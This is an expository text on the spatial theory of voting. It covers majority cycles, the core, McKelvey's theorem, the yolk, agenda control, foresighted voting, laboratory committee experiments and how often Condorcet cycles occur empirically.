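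Single-peaked preferences prevent majority cycles. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, adds that if voters prefer whichever amount is closer to their ideal, the majority always agrees with the median voter. This result is robust because a median still exists if every voter's ideal point moves.

### Two dimensions

Now suppose the town votes on two budgets together. Each voter has an ideal point in the plane and prefers the closer of any two proposals. We can count the votes between two proposals by drawing the line of points equally far from both, since each voter backs the proposal on their own side.

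Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a core requires symmetry among voters' ideal points when policy has several dimensions. If the number of voters is odd and no two share an ideal point, a policy is in the core only if it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters form pairs on exactly opposite sides of it. For example, put five voters at (0, 0), (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, −10). At most one voter from each pair supports any given move away from (0, 0), and the central voter opposes it, so it loses.

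If the voter at (0, 10) moves to (1, 10), the core disappears. The proposal (0.4, −0.02) now beats (0, 0) by 3–2, with the votes of (10, 0), (1, 10) and (0, −10). No other point can be the core, because a core point would have to be a voter's ideal point, and the other four voters are at the corners of the group, where a majority would prefer a point further in. A smaller sideways shift would have the same effect, because only a move directly towards or away from the center keeps this voter in line with the center and the voter at (0, −10).

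Other ways of guaranteeing stability don't help much. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, showed that the conditions then known for avoiding cycles fail in several dimensions if tastes differ even modestly. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, extended Plott's condition to very large electorates by treating voters as a continuous distribution. A policy is then stable only if, for every cone with its tip at that policy, the share of voters who want to move into the cone equals the share who want to move into the opposite cone.

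### McKelvey's theorem

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed how far majority votes can drift when there is no core. He assumed at least two dimensions, voters who prefer policies closer to their ideal points, sincere voting and simple majority rule. Under these conditions, a finite chain of majority votes can lead from any policy X to any other policy Y. Another chain leads back from Y to X, so all policies belong to one cycle.

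McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, dropped the assumption about distance and required only that preferences be continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide in any small region. Except in very special cases, virtually all policies, including Pareto-dominated ones, then belong to the same cycle.

### A triangle of voters

To see how such a chain works, suppose three voters are deciding how much to change the budgets for roads and schools, in millions. Voter 1 wants no change, (0, 0). Voter 2 wants 10 more for roads, (10, 0), and voter 3 wants 10 more for schools, (0, 10). The Pareto set, which contains the policies that are not Pareto-dominated, is the triangle with these ideal points as its corners. From anywhere outside the triangle, moving to its nearest point brings the policy closer to all three ideal points.

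To find a proposal that wins, take the line through two voters' ideal points and reflect the current policy across it. Both voters are exactly as far from the mirror image as from the current policy. If we stop slightly short of the mirror image, both voters gain a little and the proposal wins 2–1. This table starts from a compromise at (3, 3) and stops short by 0.1 each time, or by 0.1 in both coordinates when the line is the sloping one between voters 2 and 3:

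| Vote | New policy | Voters in favor | Distance from voter 1 | Distance from voter 2 | Distance from voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3) | – | 4.24 | 7.62 | 7.62 |
| 1 | (3, −2.9) | 1 and 2 | 4.17 | 7.58 | 13.24 |
| 2 | (−2.9, −2.9) | 1 and 3 | 4.10 | 13.22 | 13.22 |
| 3 | (12.8, 12.8) | 2 and 3 | 18.10 | 13.10 | 13.10 |
| 4 | (12.8, −12.7) | 1 and 2 | 18.03 | 13.00 | 26.06 |
| 5 | (−12.7, −12.7) | 1 and 3 | 17.96 | 26.01 | 26.01 |
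| 6 | (22.6, 22.6) | 2 and 3 | 31.96 | 25.88 | 25.88 |

The first vote already takes the policy out of the Pareto set, since all three voters prefer (3, 0) to (3, −2.9). After the third vote, everyone is worse off than at the start. If we call the starting policy C and the policies after the first, second and third votes B, A and D, the voters' rankings are ABCD, BCDA and CDAB. These are the rankings in the smallest example of an inefficient result.

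After six votes, the group has added 22.6 million to each budget, although nobody wanted to add more than 10 million to either. Almost any proposal would beat a policy this bad, so the chain of votes can lead to any policy the chair chooses. For example, a proposal to cut the roads budget by 15 million and add 5 million to schools would now win 3–0, although all three voters like it less than the compromise they started with. To reach a more distant policy, the chair would continue the reflections for longer before proposing it.

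Saari sees the same process in discussions that never reach a formal vote. In *Geometry of Chaotic and Stable Discussions*, he observes that some majority always seems to want to "improve" a proposal, however polished it is. A committee can choose a poor calculus textbook this way even if all its members sincerely want the best one. In the triangle, each amendment improves the outcome for the two voters who support it.

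People often confuse McKelvey's result with Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem about policies that change continuously rather than in jumps. Miller explains that in two dimensions, a continuous path supported by majorities essentially cannot leave the Pareto set. In the triangle, voters 1 and 2 both support moving a policy towards the line between them, but continuing past it makes both worse off. The chain in the table leaves the Pareto set only because it jumps across the boundary. Schofield's later work indicates that this barrier is specific to two dimensions.

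### When does a core survive?

Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, explains geometrically why the core disappears and how large a required majority restores it. Under a q-rule, a proposal needs q votes out of n to replace the current policy. Any q voters can agree on a change unless the policy is inside the convex hull of their ideal points, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all those points. The core is therefore the set of points that lie in the hull of every group of q voters.

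On a line, the hull of every majority contains the median. In the triangle, the hulls of the three two-voter majorities are its sides, which have no point in common. With the five voters in a cross, every majority's hull contained (0, 0) until one voter moved to (1, 10). The left edge of the hull of (10, 0), (1, 10) and (0, −10) then crossed the horizontal axis half a unit to the right of (0, 0).

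Raising q adds voters to each group, which makes the hulls larger and more likely to overlap. Saari asks when a core can be robust, meaning that it survives any sufficiently small change in the voters' ideal points. For voters who prefer closer policies, he proves that a robust core at some voter's ideal point is possible in k dimensions exactly when

k ≤ 2q − n.

Core points that are not ideal points generally disappear one dimension sooner. Schofield and McKelvey published earlier limits, but Jeffrey Banks found an error in their proofs, and Saari's paper settled the question.

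For simple majority rule, 2q − n is 1 if the number of voters is odd and 2 if it is even. An even number of voters can therefore have a robust core in the plane. Suppose one of six voters is at the center of a regular pentagon and the other five are at its corners. Replacing the central policy takes four votes, but the central voter opposes every change and at most three of the others support a move in any given direction. Small shifts in the voters' positions don't change this. Tovey (1991) identifies an even number of voters in two dimensions as the one case the classical instability theorems leave out.

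The formula also has a simple interpretation. If q voters support the current policy, its n − q opponents need to win over q − (n − q) = 2q − n of those supporters to replace it. Saari suggests that each defector must be won over with a separate issue, so a policy is vulnerable once there are more issues than necessary defectors. He applies this to the election of popes. After simple majorities had repeatedly led to rival popes, the Third Lateran Council introduced a two-thirds requirement in 1179. To replace a pope elected by two-thirds, his opponents would have to persuade half of his supporters to switch sides. The interpretation is only a guide to intuition, and the proof does not depend on it.

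Saari's condition tells us when a robust core is possible, but not whether a particular electorate has one. A theorem by Joseph Greenberg gives the majority that guarantees a core wherever the ideal points are. In k dimensions, q must be more than k/(k + 1) of the voters. For a legislature of 435 members, the two conditions give:

| Dimensions | Votes needed for a robust core to be possible | Votes needed to guarantee a core |
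|---|---|---|
| 1 | 218 | 218 |
| 2 | 219 | 291 |
| 3 | 219 | 327 |
| 4 | 220 | 349 |
| 10 | 223 | 396 |
| 100 | 268 | 431 |

The gap between the columns is large. Saari points out that if a proposal needs 50.01% of the vote, a city of about half a million voters could have a core with 100 issues, but the voters would have to be in suitable positions. Miller's two computer-generated distributions of 435 voters in a plane give a better idea of a typical case. One is spread out and the other is split into two clusters, and both have a core if a proposal needs 230 votes, about 53%.

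The guarantee can't be improved in general, because some electorates have no core at any lower requirement. Cres and Tvede give the example of several self-interested people dividing a cake. Whatever the division, someone has a share that the others can agree to take and divide among themselves. With m people, the division has m − 1 dimensions, because the last share is whatever remains. Greenberg's threshold is then m − 1 votes, and guaranteeing a core requires more than that, which means unanimity.

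A higher requirement also makes policy harder to change. Saari places eleven voters on a line at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11:

| Votes needed | Core |
|---|---|
| 6 | 6 only |
| 7 | 5 to 7 |
| 8 | 4 to 8 |
| 11 | 1 to 11 |

Once the current policy is in the core, no proposal can get enough votes to replace it. Under unanimity, a policy of 1 would stay in place even if ten of the eleven voters wanted a higher number. Saari therefore recommends the smallest majority that gives a robust core for the number of issues a group usually faces.

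### A path exists, but must a group follow it?

McKelvey's theorem establishes that a chain of majority votes to any policy exists. It doesn't predict that a group will follow the chain, or even that it is likely to drift outward, so the view that "anything can happen" under majority rule misreads it. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) describes how the theorems gave rise to this view. Some scholars even thought the theorems made a science of politics impossible.

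In the triangle, many other proposals would have won at each stage. After the third vote, anyone could have proposed returning to (3, 3), and everyone would have voted for it. The chain continues outward only if somebody keeps choosing proposals that lead outward and nobody else intervenes.

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list what a chair would need in order to use the theorem:

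- The chair alone chooses the proposals and knows every voter's preferences.
- Voters act on even the smallest difference between two proposals.
- Voters don't look ahead, or can't because they see only one new proposal at a time.
- The current policy enters the voting first.
- There is no limit on the number of proposals or on how much they differ.

McKelvey himself recognized most of these limitations. The second is especially demanding. In the second vote in the triangle, voter 3 supports a policy that is 13.22 from the ideal instead of 13.24. If voter 3 ignored so small a gain, the proposal would fail. (Foresight and the rules of procedure are the subject of the next section.)

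Moving inward is much easier. Feld and colleagues show that a chair can reach any policy closer to the center of the electorate (defined exactly below) in at most two votes. So if several people can make proposals, none of them can easily keep the policy at an extreme.

When a core exists, a chain of votes can also lead towards stability. In *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026) study an even number of voters, at least four, with a single core policy in the interior of the policy space. For example, four voters at the corners of a square have their core where the diagonals cross. The core policy only ties with some of its rivals, so it can't replace every other policy in a single vote. But they prove that from any starting point, some finite chain of majority votes reaches it. This result also shows only which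 paths exist, not which one a group will take.

### How far can one vote move the policy?

The yolk gives an exact limit on how far majority votes can drift. A median line has no more than half the voters' ideal points on either side. With an odd number of voters, a policy is in the core exactly when every median line passes through it. If the median lines have no common point, the yolk is the smallest circle that meets all of them. Its center marks the middle of the electorate, and its radius r measures how far the voters are from Plott's symmetry.

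Suppose the current policy is a distance d from the center of the yolk, which has radius r. A new proposal can win only if it is no further from the current policy than that policy's mirror image across the median line perpendicular to the move. This line passes through the yolk, so it is at most d + r from the current policy, and the mirror image is at most 2(d + r) away. The longest possible move therefore goes straight through the yolk's center to a point d + 2r from the center on the other side. So one vote can take the policy at most 2r further from the center, and k votes at most 2kr.

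In the triangle, the yolk is the circle that touches all three sides. Its radius is 2.93, so each vote can move the policy outward by at most twice that, or 5.86. The six votes in the table moved it outward by 5.7, 2.4, 5.7, 4.5, 3.6 and 5.7, or 27.7 in all. The policy drifted quickly because the yolk is large compared with the distances between the voters. If the radius were 0.1, covering the same distance would take at least 139 votes.

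Moving outward at close to the maximum rate also requires large swings from one side of the yolk to the other. Feld and colleagues calculate what happens if a rule or custom limits the size of each change. With a yolk of radius 1 and a maximum change of 6, one vote can move a policy from a distance of 2 from the yolk's center to at most 4, from 10 to at most 10.58, and from 30 to at most 30.20.

How much these limits matter depends on the size of the yolk in real groups. In Miller's simulations, the yolk shrinks as more voters are drawn at random. With several hundred voters, its radius is about a quarter of its size in most small groups. Craig Tovey proved that for random samples from a suitably centered distribution, the expected radius approaches zero as the number of voters grows.

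A large electorate doesn't guarantee a small yolk when opinion is polarized. In Miller's clustered example, 218 members are on one side and 217 on the other, much like the recent US House of Representatives. The yolk is far larger than in the spread-out example and lies against the inner edge of the majority's cluster. If one member moved from the majority to the minority, the yolk would jump to the other side.

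### What if small gains are not enough?

The chain in the triangle depends on people voting for tiny improvements. In practice, change has costs, and voters may give the current policy the benefit of the doubt. Tovey (1992), in *Dynamical Convergence in the Euclidean Spatial Model*, supposes that people support a new proposal only if it is more than some amount ε closer to their ideal point. He proves two results, for any number of voters and dimensions:

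- If ε is greater than r, at least one policy is unbeatable.
- If ε is greater than 2r, there are no cycles, and every sequence of successful proposals ends at an unbeatable policy.

The first result holds because the yolk's center is unbeatable. If a proposal moves policy away from the center in any direction, the median line perpendicular to that direction is at most r from the center. At least half the voters are on that line or on the near side of it, and none of them can gain more than r from the move.

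For the second result, Tovey shows that every successful proposal brings the policy at least ε − 2r closer to the yolk's center. A policy at distance d from the center therefore reaches an unbeatable one within (d − r)/(ε − 2r) votes, rounded up. If r is 0.1 and voters insist on a gain of 1, a policy 27.8 from the center settles within 35 votes. For this bound to apply in the triangle, ε would have to exceed 5.86, more than half the distance between voters 1 and 2. A much smaller ε would block the chain in the table, but Tovey's theorem wouldn't rule out others.

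Requiring proposals to differ from the current policy by a minimum distance has a weaker effect, because a proposal can be very different and still offer its supporters almost nothing. Feld and Grofman (1996) show in *Stability Induced by "No-Quibbling"* that if this distance, m, is greater than 2r, no permitted proposal can beat a policy within m/2 − r of the yolk's center. But a group that starts outside this region may never reach it. In the triangle, the first four policies form a cycle, with each step covering at least 5.9, slightly more than 2r. Tovey shows that a larger minimum distance wouldn't prevent cycles either, because three voters in a triangle can always cycle among policies further out.

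## Do foresight and rules of procedure prevent bad outcomes?

Sincere voters elect Fred because they judge each vote on its own. Foresighted voters back whichever alternative leads to the better final result, even if they prefer the other one. If Fred's 30 voters do this, he loses.

### Fred's election with foresight

The agenda is the same as before. Deanna meets Elaine, and the winner of each vote then meets Connie, Barb, Ann and Fred in turn. Suppose that all the voters know this order and one another's rankings. The last vote is the easiest to predict, so we start there and work backwards:

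1. **The vote against Fred.** Nothing follows it, so everyone votes sincerely. Fred beats Ann and loses to anyone else.
2. **The vote against Ann.** If Ann wins, she will lose to Fred, so a vote for Ann is a vote for Fred. Her opponent, by contrast, would go on to beat Fred. The voters are therefore choosing between the opponent and Fred, and Fred loses, by 20–10 if the opponent is Barb and by 30–0 if it is Connie, Deanna or Elaine.
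3. **The vote against Barb.** Whoever wins this vote will win the election. Barb beats Connie, Deanna or Elaine by 20–10.
4. **The first two votes.** Barb will win the election whatever happens here, so these votes make no difference.

If Connie survives the first two votes, the rest of the election goes like this:

| Vote | Final results at stake | Groups voting for the winner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
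| Connie against Barb | Connie or Barb | 1 and 2 | Barb wins 20–10 |
| Barb against Ann | Barb or Fred | 1 and 2 | Barb wins 20–10 |
| Barb against Fred | Barb or Fred | 1 and 2 | Barb wins 20–10 |

Only group 1 has to change its vote. In the sincere election, it helped its first choice, Ann, beat Barb, but its last choice, Fred, eventually won. Now it votes for Barb, its second choice. Six of its ten members would be enough, since Barb would then beat Ann 16–14.

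Barb is not Pareto-dominated, because group 2 ranks her first. But group 3 ranks her last and would have preferred Fred, so foresight has removed the inefficiency without making everyone better off.

### Covered alternatives

Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast published a shortcut in 1984 for finding the foresighted result of any agenda of this kind. It builds a list, starting with the alternative that enters last and working backward through the order of entry. An alternative joins the list only if it beats everything already on it, and the last one to join wins. In Fred's election, the list starts with Fred. Ann loses to him and stays off, but Barb beats him and joins. Connie, Elaine and Deanna all lose to Barb, so Barb wins.

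The shortcut also shows which alternatives can never win. Miller defines covering as follows: X covers Y if X beats Y and also beats everything that Y beats. The uncovered set contains the alternatives that nothing covers. Take the smallest example of an inefficient result, with the rankings ABCD, BCDA and CDAB:

| Alternative | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C and D |
| B | C and D | A |
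| C | A and D | B |
| D | A | B and C |

C covers D because it beats both D and A, the only alternative that D beats. Nothing covers A, B or C, so these three form the uncovered set.

Suppose D were the foresighted result. D would have to beat everything else on the list, so the list could contain only D and perhaps A. But C beats both of them, so C would have joined the list when its turn came. If C joined before D, D could not have joined. If C joined after D, D would not be the last one added. So D can't win, and the same argument works for any covered alternative under any agenda of this kind.

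The uncovered set lies inside the Pareto set because unanimous preference implies covering. If every voter prefers X to Y, then X beats Y. If a majority also prefers Y to some Z, everyone in that majority prefers X to Z, so X beats Z too. X therefore covers Y. In Fred's election, Connie covers Deanna, Elaine and Fred, so the uncovered set is Ann, Barb and Connie.

Some uncovered alternatives may be unable to win under any order of entry. Those that can win under at least one order form the Banks set, which Jeffrey Banks described in 1985. Grofman and Godfrey (2014), in *Aspiration Models of Committee Decision Making*, note that it is a subset of the uncovered set, so it too lies inside the Pareto set. An alternative is in the Banks set if it is the last member of a list in which each alternative beats all the earlier ones, and no alternative outside the list beats every member. In both examples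 here, the Banks set and the uncovered set are the same.

Covering also limits how far policy can drift in several dimensions. With a yolk of radius r, one vote can move policy at most 2r further from the yolk's center, so the center can lose only to policies within 2r of it. A policy more than 4r away can beat only policies more than 2r away, and the center beats all of those, so the center covers it. If the center is on the agenda, foresighted voters will therefore finish within 4r of it. In the triangle of voters, 4r is 11.7, whereas the third vote had already taken the budgets 14.0 from the center.

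### What the voters need to know

The guarantee of efficiency assumes that voters know enough about one another's preferences to predict every later vote. It also assumes that they know the whole agenda in advance, that nobody adds a proposal halfway through, and that voters make no mistakes, or too few to change a result. Miller doubts that people can make the necessary calculations when there are many alternatives.

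The result is also efficient only compared with the other alternatives on the agenda. If Ann and Fred were the only candidates, Fred would win even if voters had foresight, although everyone prefers Connie to him.

Even a voter who can predict the result may have reasons not to act on that prediction. In the 1950s, Representative Adam Clayton Powell repeatedly proposed amending bills for federal aid to education so that states with segregated schools would receive none. In Miller's simplified account, Northern Democrats most wanted the amended bill and least wanted no bill. Southern Democrats preferred the original bill, then no bill, and Republicans preferred no bill, then the amended bill. No bloc had a majority, so if everyone voted sincerely, the amendment would pass and the amended bill would then fail. Northern Democrats could have secured the original bill, their second choice, by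 voting against the amendment. But Miller points out that this vote could have angered their liberal and African American constituents, who would have seen the vote without knowing the reason for it.

### The agenda still affects who wins

This table compares how many of the 360 possible agendas each candidate wins:

| Winner | Sincere voters | Foresighted voters |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60 | 60 |
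| Barb | 168 | 240 |
| Connie | 72 | 60 |
| Deanna | 30 | 0 |
| Elaine | 18 | 0 |
| Fred | 12 | 0 |

When voters have foresight, the result depends only on who enters last. Connie wins if Ann is last, Ann wins if Barb is last, and Barb wins otherwise. A setter from any of the three groups can therefore still get that group's first choice. But for groups 1 and 3, no order that works with sincere voters also works with foresighted ones. Group 1's setter, for example, puts Ann last if voters are sincere. If they have foresight, the setter puts Barb last, because only Ann can beat Barb.

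Miller shows that entering the voting late generally helps an alternative when voters are sincere but generally hurts it when they are foresighted. In legislatures that vote on amendments first and then on the bill as a whole, the status quo enters last, so foresight tends to make it easier to change.

A setter has even more power if the agenda is not fixed in advance. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, study a setter who makes one proposal at a time and adapts each to the result of the previous vote. The voters look ahead, and the setter can't make binding promises about later proposals. The setter still gets her favorite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial policy, if preferences meet a condition that holds in many settings, including policy spaces and the division of money. If the setter is a member of the group, this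 outcome is efficient, but it may be bad for everyone else.

Ordeshook and Schwartz's *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) criticized earlier work for considering only amendment agendas, in which each vote is in effect between two alternatives. Congress often uses other kinds, and once these are allowed, the agenda has more influence even over foresighted voters.

Under the successive procedure, foresight can cause an inefficient result. Suppose three voters with rankings ABCD, BCDA and CDAB consider the proposals in the order D, A, B, C, and stop as soon as one passes. Sincere voters, who accept a proposal only if they prefer it to everything still to come, reject D 3–0 and A 2–1. They then choose B over C by 2–1, which is an efficient result.

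Foresighted voters again work backwards:

- If only B and C remain, B will win.
- When A comes up, the choice is therefore between A and B, so A will pass 2–1.
- When D comes up, the choice is therefore between D and A. Voters 2 and 3 prefer D, so it passes 2–1.

All three voters prefer C to D, but the two who accept D correctly expect that rejecting it would lead to A. Miller explains that foresighted voting under this procedure gives the same result as sincere voting on pairs in the reverse order. Foresighted voting can therefore produce any member of the top cycle, including a Pareto-dominated one.

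### Stability through rules

Shepsle and Weingast also looked for stability in the rules of legislatures. A policy can last even if a majority would prefer another one, as long as the rules prevent anyone from proposing the change. They called this a structure-induced equilibrium.

One such rule is to vote on a single issue at a time. In the triangle, only voter 2 wants more for roads and only voter 3 wants more for schools. So if each proposal can change only one budget, leaving both unchanged is stable. A proposal to add 4 million to both would win 2–1, but the rule forbids it.

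Committees provide stability in another way, since they can control which proposals reach the full legislature. Suppose a town's library budget is 20. The median member of the library committee wants 30, the median member of the council wants 50, and everyone prefers amounts closer to their ideal. The result depends on the committee's powers:

| Rule | What happens | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| The council can amend the committee's bill freely | The council would raise any bill to 50, which the committee likes less than 20, so it doesn't propose one | 20 |
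| The council can't amend the bill | The committee proposes 30 and the council accepts | 30 |
| The council can amend the bill, but the committee can veto the final version | The council raises the budget as far as the committee will tolerate | Just under 40 |

*The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (Shepsle and Weingast 1987) is mainly about the last of these powers. In the US Congress, a conference committee settles the differences between the House and Senate versions of a bill, and each chamber must then accept or reject the result as a whole. Members of the committee that wrote the bill usually take part, so they can resist changes that their chamber made earlier. A chamber that foresees this has a reason to limit its amendments.

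A stable result can still be inefficient. If nobody on the council wants less than 30, everyone would prefer 30 to the first result in the table. The committee blocks the bill only because it can't stop the council from raising the budget further. Voting on one issue at a time can also keep an inefficient policy in place. Suppose there are three budgets, and each of three voters wants to add 10 million to a different one and leave the other two unchanged. Two of the three voters oppose each increase, so nothing changes. But adding 3 million to all three budgets would reduce the policy's distance from each voter's ideal from 10 to about 8.2.

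William Riker objected in 1980 that groups also choose their rules. People who keep losing under one set of rules will try to replace it, so the dispute moves from policies to procedures. He called institutions "congealed tastes". In the triangle, voters 2 and 3 both lose from the rule that keeps the budgets separate, and together they have the votes to abolish it. If everyone can predict which policy each rule will produce, a majority cycle among the policies becomes a majority cycle among the rules.

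I think Riker is right that rules can't remove the underlying disagreement, but they can still slow its effects. Voters 2 and 3 might hesitate to abolish the rule, because voter 1 could then propose a deal that helps one of them at the other's expense. A rule also covers many future decisions, and members may not know whether it will help or hurt them. Many groups require more than a simple majority to change their rules, which makes it harder for those who lose under a rule to change it.

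### Committees in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether majority rule is as unstable in practice as the theory allows. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, Fiorina and Plott (1978) asked five-member committees to choose a point in a plane. Each member's payment depended on the point chosen, so the experimenters knew everyone's preferences and could control whether a core existed. Members could propose alternatives to the current point, and the committee finished when a majority voted to stop.

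When there was a core, the results clustered tightly around it. Of the 14 distinct models that Grofman and Godfrey count in the study, more than half clearly failed, and the core predicted best. More surprisingly, committees without a core also made clustered choices, and they had hardly any more trouble reaching a decision than committees with one. Members' behavior changed considerably when the payments were much lower, which is a reason for caution about experiments in which people have little at stake.

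*Committee Decisions under Alternative Procedural Rules* (Kormendi and Plott, 1980) compared simple majority rule with closed rules, using a method that gave members preferences without paying them money. The core under the rule in use predicted the results fairly well in every case, which supports the idea that procedures can create stable outcomes. But *Experiments on the Core* (1981) found that when members could discuss their choices freely, other things mattered besides whether a core existed.

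*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes a large flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those. Plott and Levine, who were members and had a chance to shape the agenda, designed it to produce the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet.

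The agenda divided the options into sets, and members chose between the sets. A member might choose the set with their favorite option, avoid the one with their least favorite, or compare the averages. Plott and Levine built a model that assigned probabilities to such rules instead of assuming that everyone could foresee the final result. They then ran experiments and concluded that the club's decision was not an accident. Foresight does little to prevent bad outcomes when members can't predict how everyone else will vote.

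For many years, nobody could explain why results clustered in committees without a core. Grofman and Godfrey report that William Bianco and co-authors returned to the problem in 2006, after developing a computer method for locating the uncovered set. Bianco's group reanalyzed nearly a dozen earlier experiments, including Fiorina and Plott's, and found 90% of the results inside that set.

This is good evidence that committees avoid extreme policies, but it doesn't show that the members were foresighted. Members in these experiments made proposals as they went along, whereas the theorem about foresighted voting assumes a known agenda. Godfrey, Feld and Grofman could also account for 90% of the results with a rival explanation, that groups settle on policies that few others can beat. The policy that loses to the fewest others, called the "strong point", lies very close to the center of the yolk.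 Both explanations predict the core when one exists, and their predictions are almost the same when the yolk is small. Grofman and Godfrey add that neither specifies how a group choosing from infinitely many policies reaches such a result.

Sauermann (2016), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, used two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of preferences, but had each committee make several decisions while its members' preferences stayed the same. As in the earlier work, the absence of a core had no noticeable effect on behavior. But decisions moved away from the core as the experiment went on, perhaps partly because members who meet repeatedly can take turns or return favors. Experiments with a single decision may therefore overstate how closely real committees follow the core, since most meet more than once.

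## How often do majority cycles occur?

If voters ranked three alternatives at random, about 9% of large elections would produce a majority cycle. In the largest collections of ranked ballots and voter surveys, the rate is around 1% or less.

### Random rankings

Suppose each voter is equally likely to hold any of the possible rankings, independently of everyone else. Theorists call this model the impartial culture. Three voters and three alternatives allow 6³ = 216 equally likely profiles. Twelve of these produce a cycle, because three voters can divide the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB among themselves in six ways, and the rankings ACB, CBA and BAC in another six. The chance of a cycle is therefore 12/216, or 5.6%. As the number of voters grows, it rises towards

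1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%.

More alternatives make a Condorcet winner less likely. Harrison-Trainor lists the limits for large electorates, which imply these chances that there is no Condorcet winner:

| Alternatives | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Condorcet winner | 9% | 18% | 25% | 32% | 37% | 42% | 45% | 49% |

With four or more alternatives, there can also be a cycle below a Condorcet winner, so the chance of a cycle somewhere is higher than the chance that there is no Condorcet winner. If we assume that every profile is equally likely, rather than that each voter is equally likely to have any ranking, the chance of a cycle with three alternatives is 1/16, as we saw from the volume of the octahedron.

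If voters' rankings are random, the chance of a cycle among three alternatives is below 1/4, even though two of the eight possible patterns of wins are cycles, because each voter's ranking is consistent. In Saari's cube, each voter's corner is 0.58 from the plane without cycles but 1.63 from the cyclic axis, so the group's result varies only half as much along the axis as it does in any direction on the plane. Harrison-Trainor proves more generally that, for any number of alternatives, the more cyclic a set of margins is, the less likely it is to occur. Cycles still become more common as alternatives are added, partly because the number of cyclic dimensions grows faster than the number of basic ones.

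These models are useful benchmarks, but they don't forecast real elections. In the impartial culture, voters are drawn from a population that is exactly tied on every pair of alternatives. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, point out that an odd number of voters can never reproduce those ties. Any majority preference among them, cyclic or not, therefore results from sampling chance, however many voters there are.

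If the population leans even slightly one way on each pair of candidates, a large enough sample of voters will almost always lean the same way. As the sample grows, the chance of a cycle approaches zero if the population's majorities are consistent, or 100% if they are cyclic. Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann found that a spatial model fitted real ranked ballots better than the other models they tried. In that model, the chance of a cycle among three candidates falls from 5% with 100 voters to 0.5% with 1,000 and 0.06% with 10,000.

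The assumption that every profile is equally likely allows for electorates that aren't tied, but it too ignores what the alternatives are and why people might prefer them.

### What makes cycles less likely?

Single-peaked preferences prevent majority cycles, but the condition is restrictive. If all voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, they can hold only four of the six possible rankings of three alternatives, 16 of the 120 rankings of five, and 64 of the 5,040 rankings of seven.

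Amartya Sen found a weaker condition, called value restriction. For every three alternatives, the voters must agree that one of them is not best, not worst or not in the middle. This works because a cycle needs voters with all three of its rankings. To block both cycles, at least one ranking must be missing from ABC, BCA and CAB, and at least one from ACB, CBA and BAC. If ABC is missing from the first set, there are three possibilities for the second:

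| Also missing | What the voters agree on | Name of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| BAC | C is never last | Single-peaked |
| ACB | A is never first | Single-troughed |
| CBA | B is never in the middle | Polarized |

In the polarized case, everyone ranks B either first or last. B therefore beats both other alternatives or loses to both, so it can't be part of a cycle.

In a large electorate, somebody is likely to hold almost every ranking, so even this condition rarely applies exactly. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, show that majority rule can still avoid a cycle when all six rankings are present. Opposite rankings cancel, as they do in Saari's triangle, so it is enough for the remaining surpluses to be single-peaked.

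A majority cycle can still occur when a high proportion of voters have single-peaked preferences. Suppose 50 voters have the ranking ABC, 50 have BCA and one has CAB. All but the last have single-peaked preferences along the line A, B, C. Yet A beats B 51–50, B beats C 100–1, and C beats A 51–50.

Such cases require a close balance between large groups, which a small amount of agreement among other voters can upset. Suppose 10,000 people in an electorate of a million share the ranking ABC, and everyone else ranks at random. The random voters will typically produce margins of around 1,000 votes. The 10,000 who agree shift every margin by 10,000 in favor of ABC, so ABC is almost certain to be the majority ranking. Feld and Grofman suggest that the news media could have this effect by describing politics in terms of left and right, even if most people don't think that way consistently. Cycles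 could still occur if several groups each had a different ordering in mind.

In Saari's decomposition, the basic component of any single ranking outweighs the cyclic one. When many people share a ranking, both components grow in the same proportion, so the basic one stays dominant. A cycle becomes possible only when the basic components of different groups largely cancel.

### Surveys of voters

Most elections record only each voter's first choice, so researchers often use surveys to work out full rankings. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, reviewed earlier studies that had found cycles in 25 of 265 elections (9.4%). That is close to the impartial-culture figure for three alternatives, but the studies were not a random sample, and researchers are more likely to write about an election if it contains a cycle. Van Deemen concluded that the practical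 importance of cycles was still unsettled.

Regenwetter and colleagues used eight national surveys from the United States, Germany and France, each covering three candidates or parties. They drew 10,000 random samples of each size from each survey and found that cycles were rare. Much more often, a sample had a consistent majority ranking that differed from the full survey's. Of the three-person samples from a 1976 German survey, 2% had a cycle, while 52% chose a different winner than the full survey did. Of the samples of 2,000 people, almost none had a cycle, but about 19% still chose the wrong winner.

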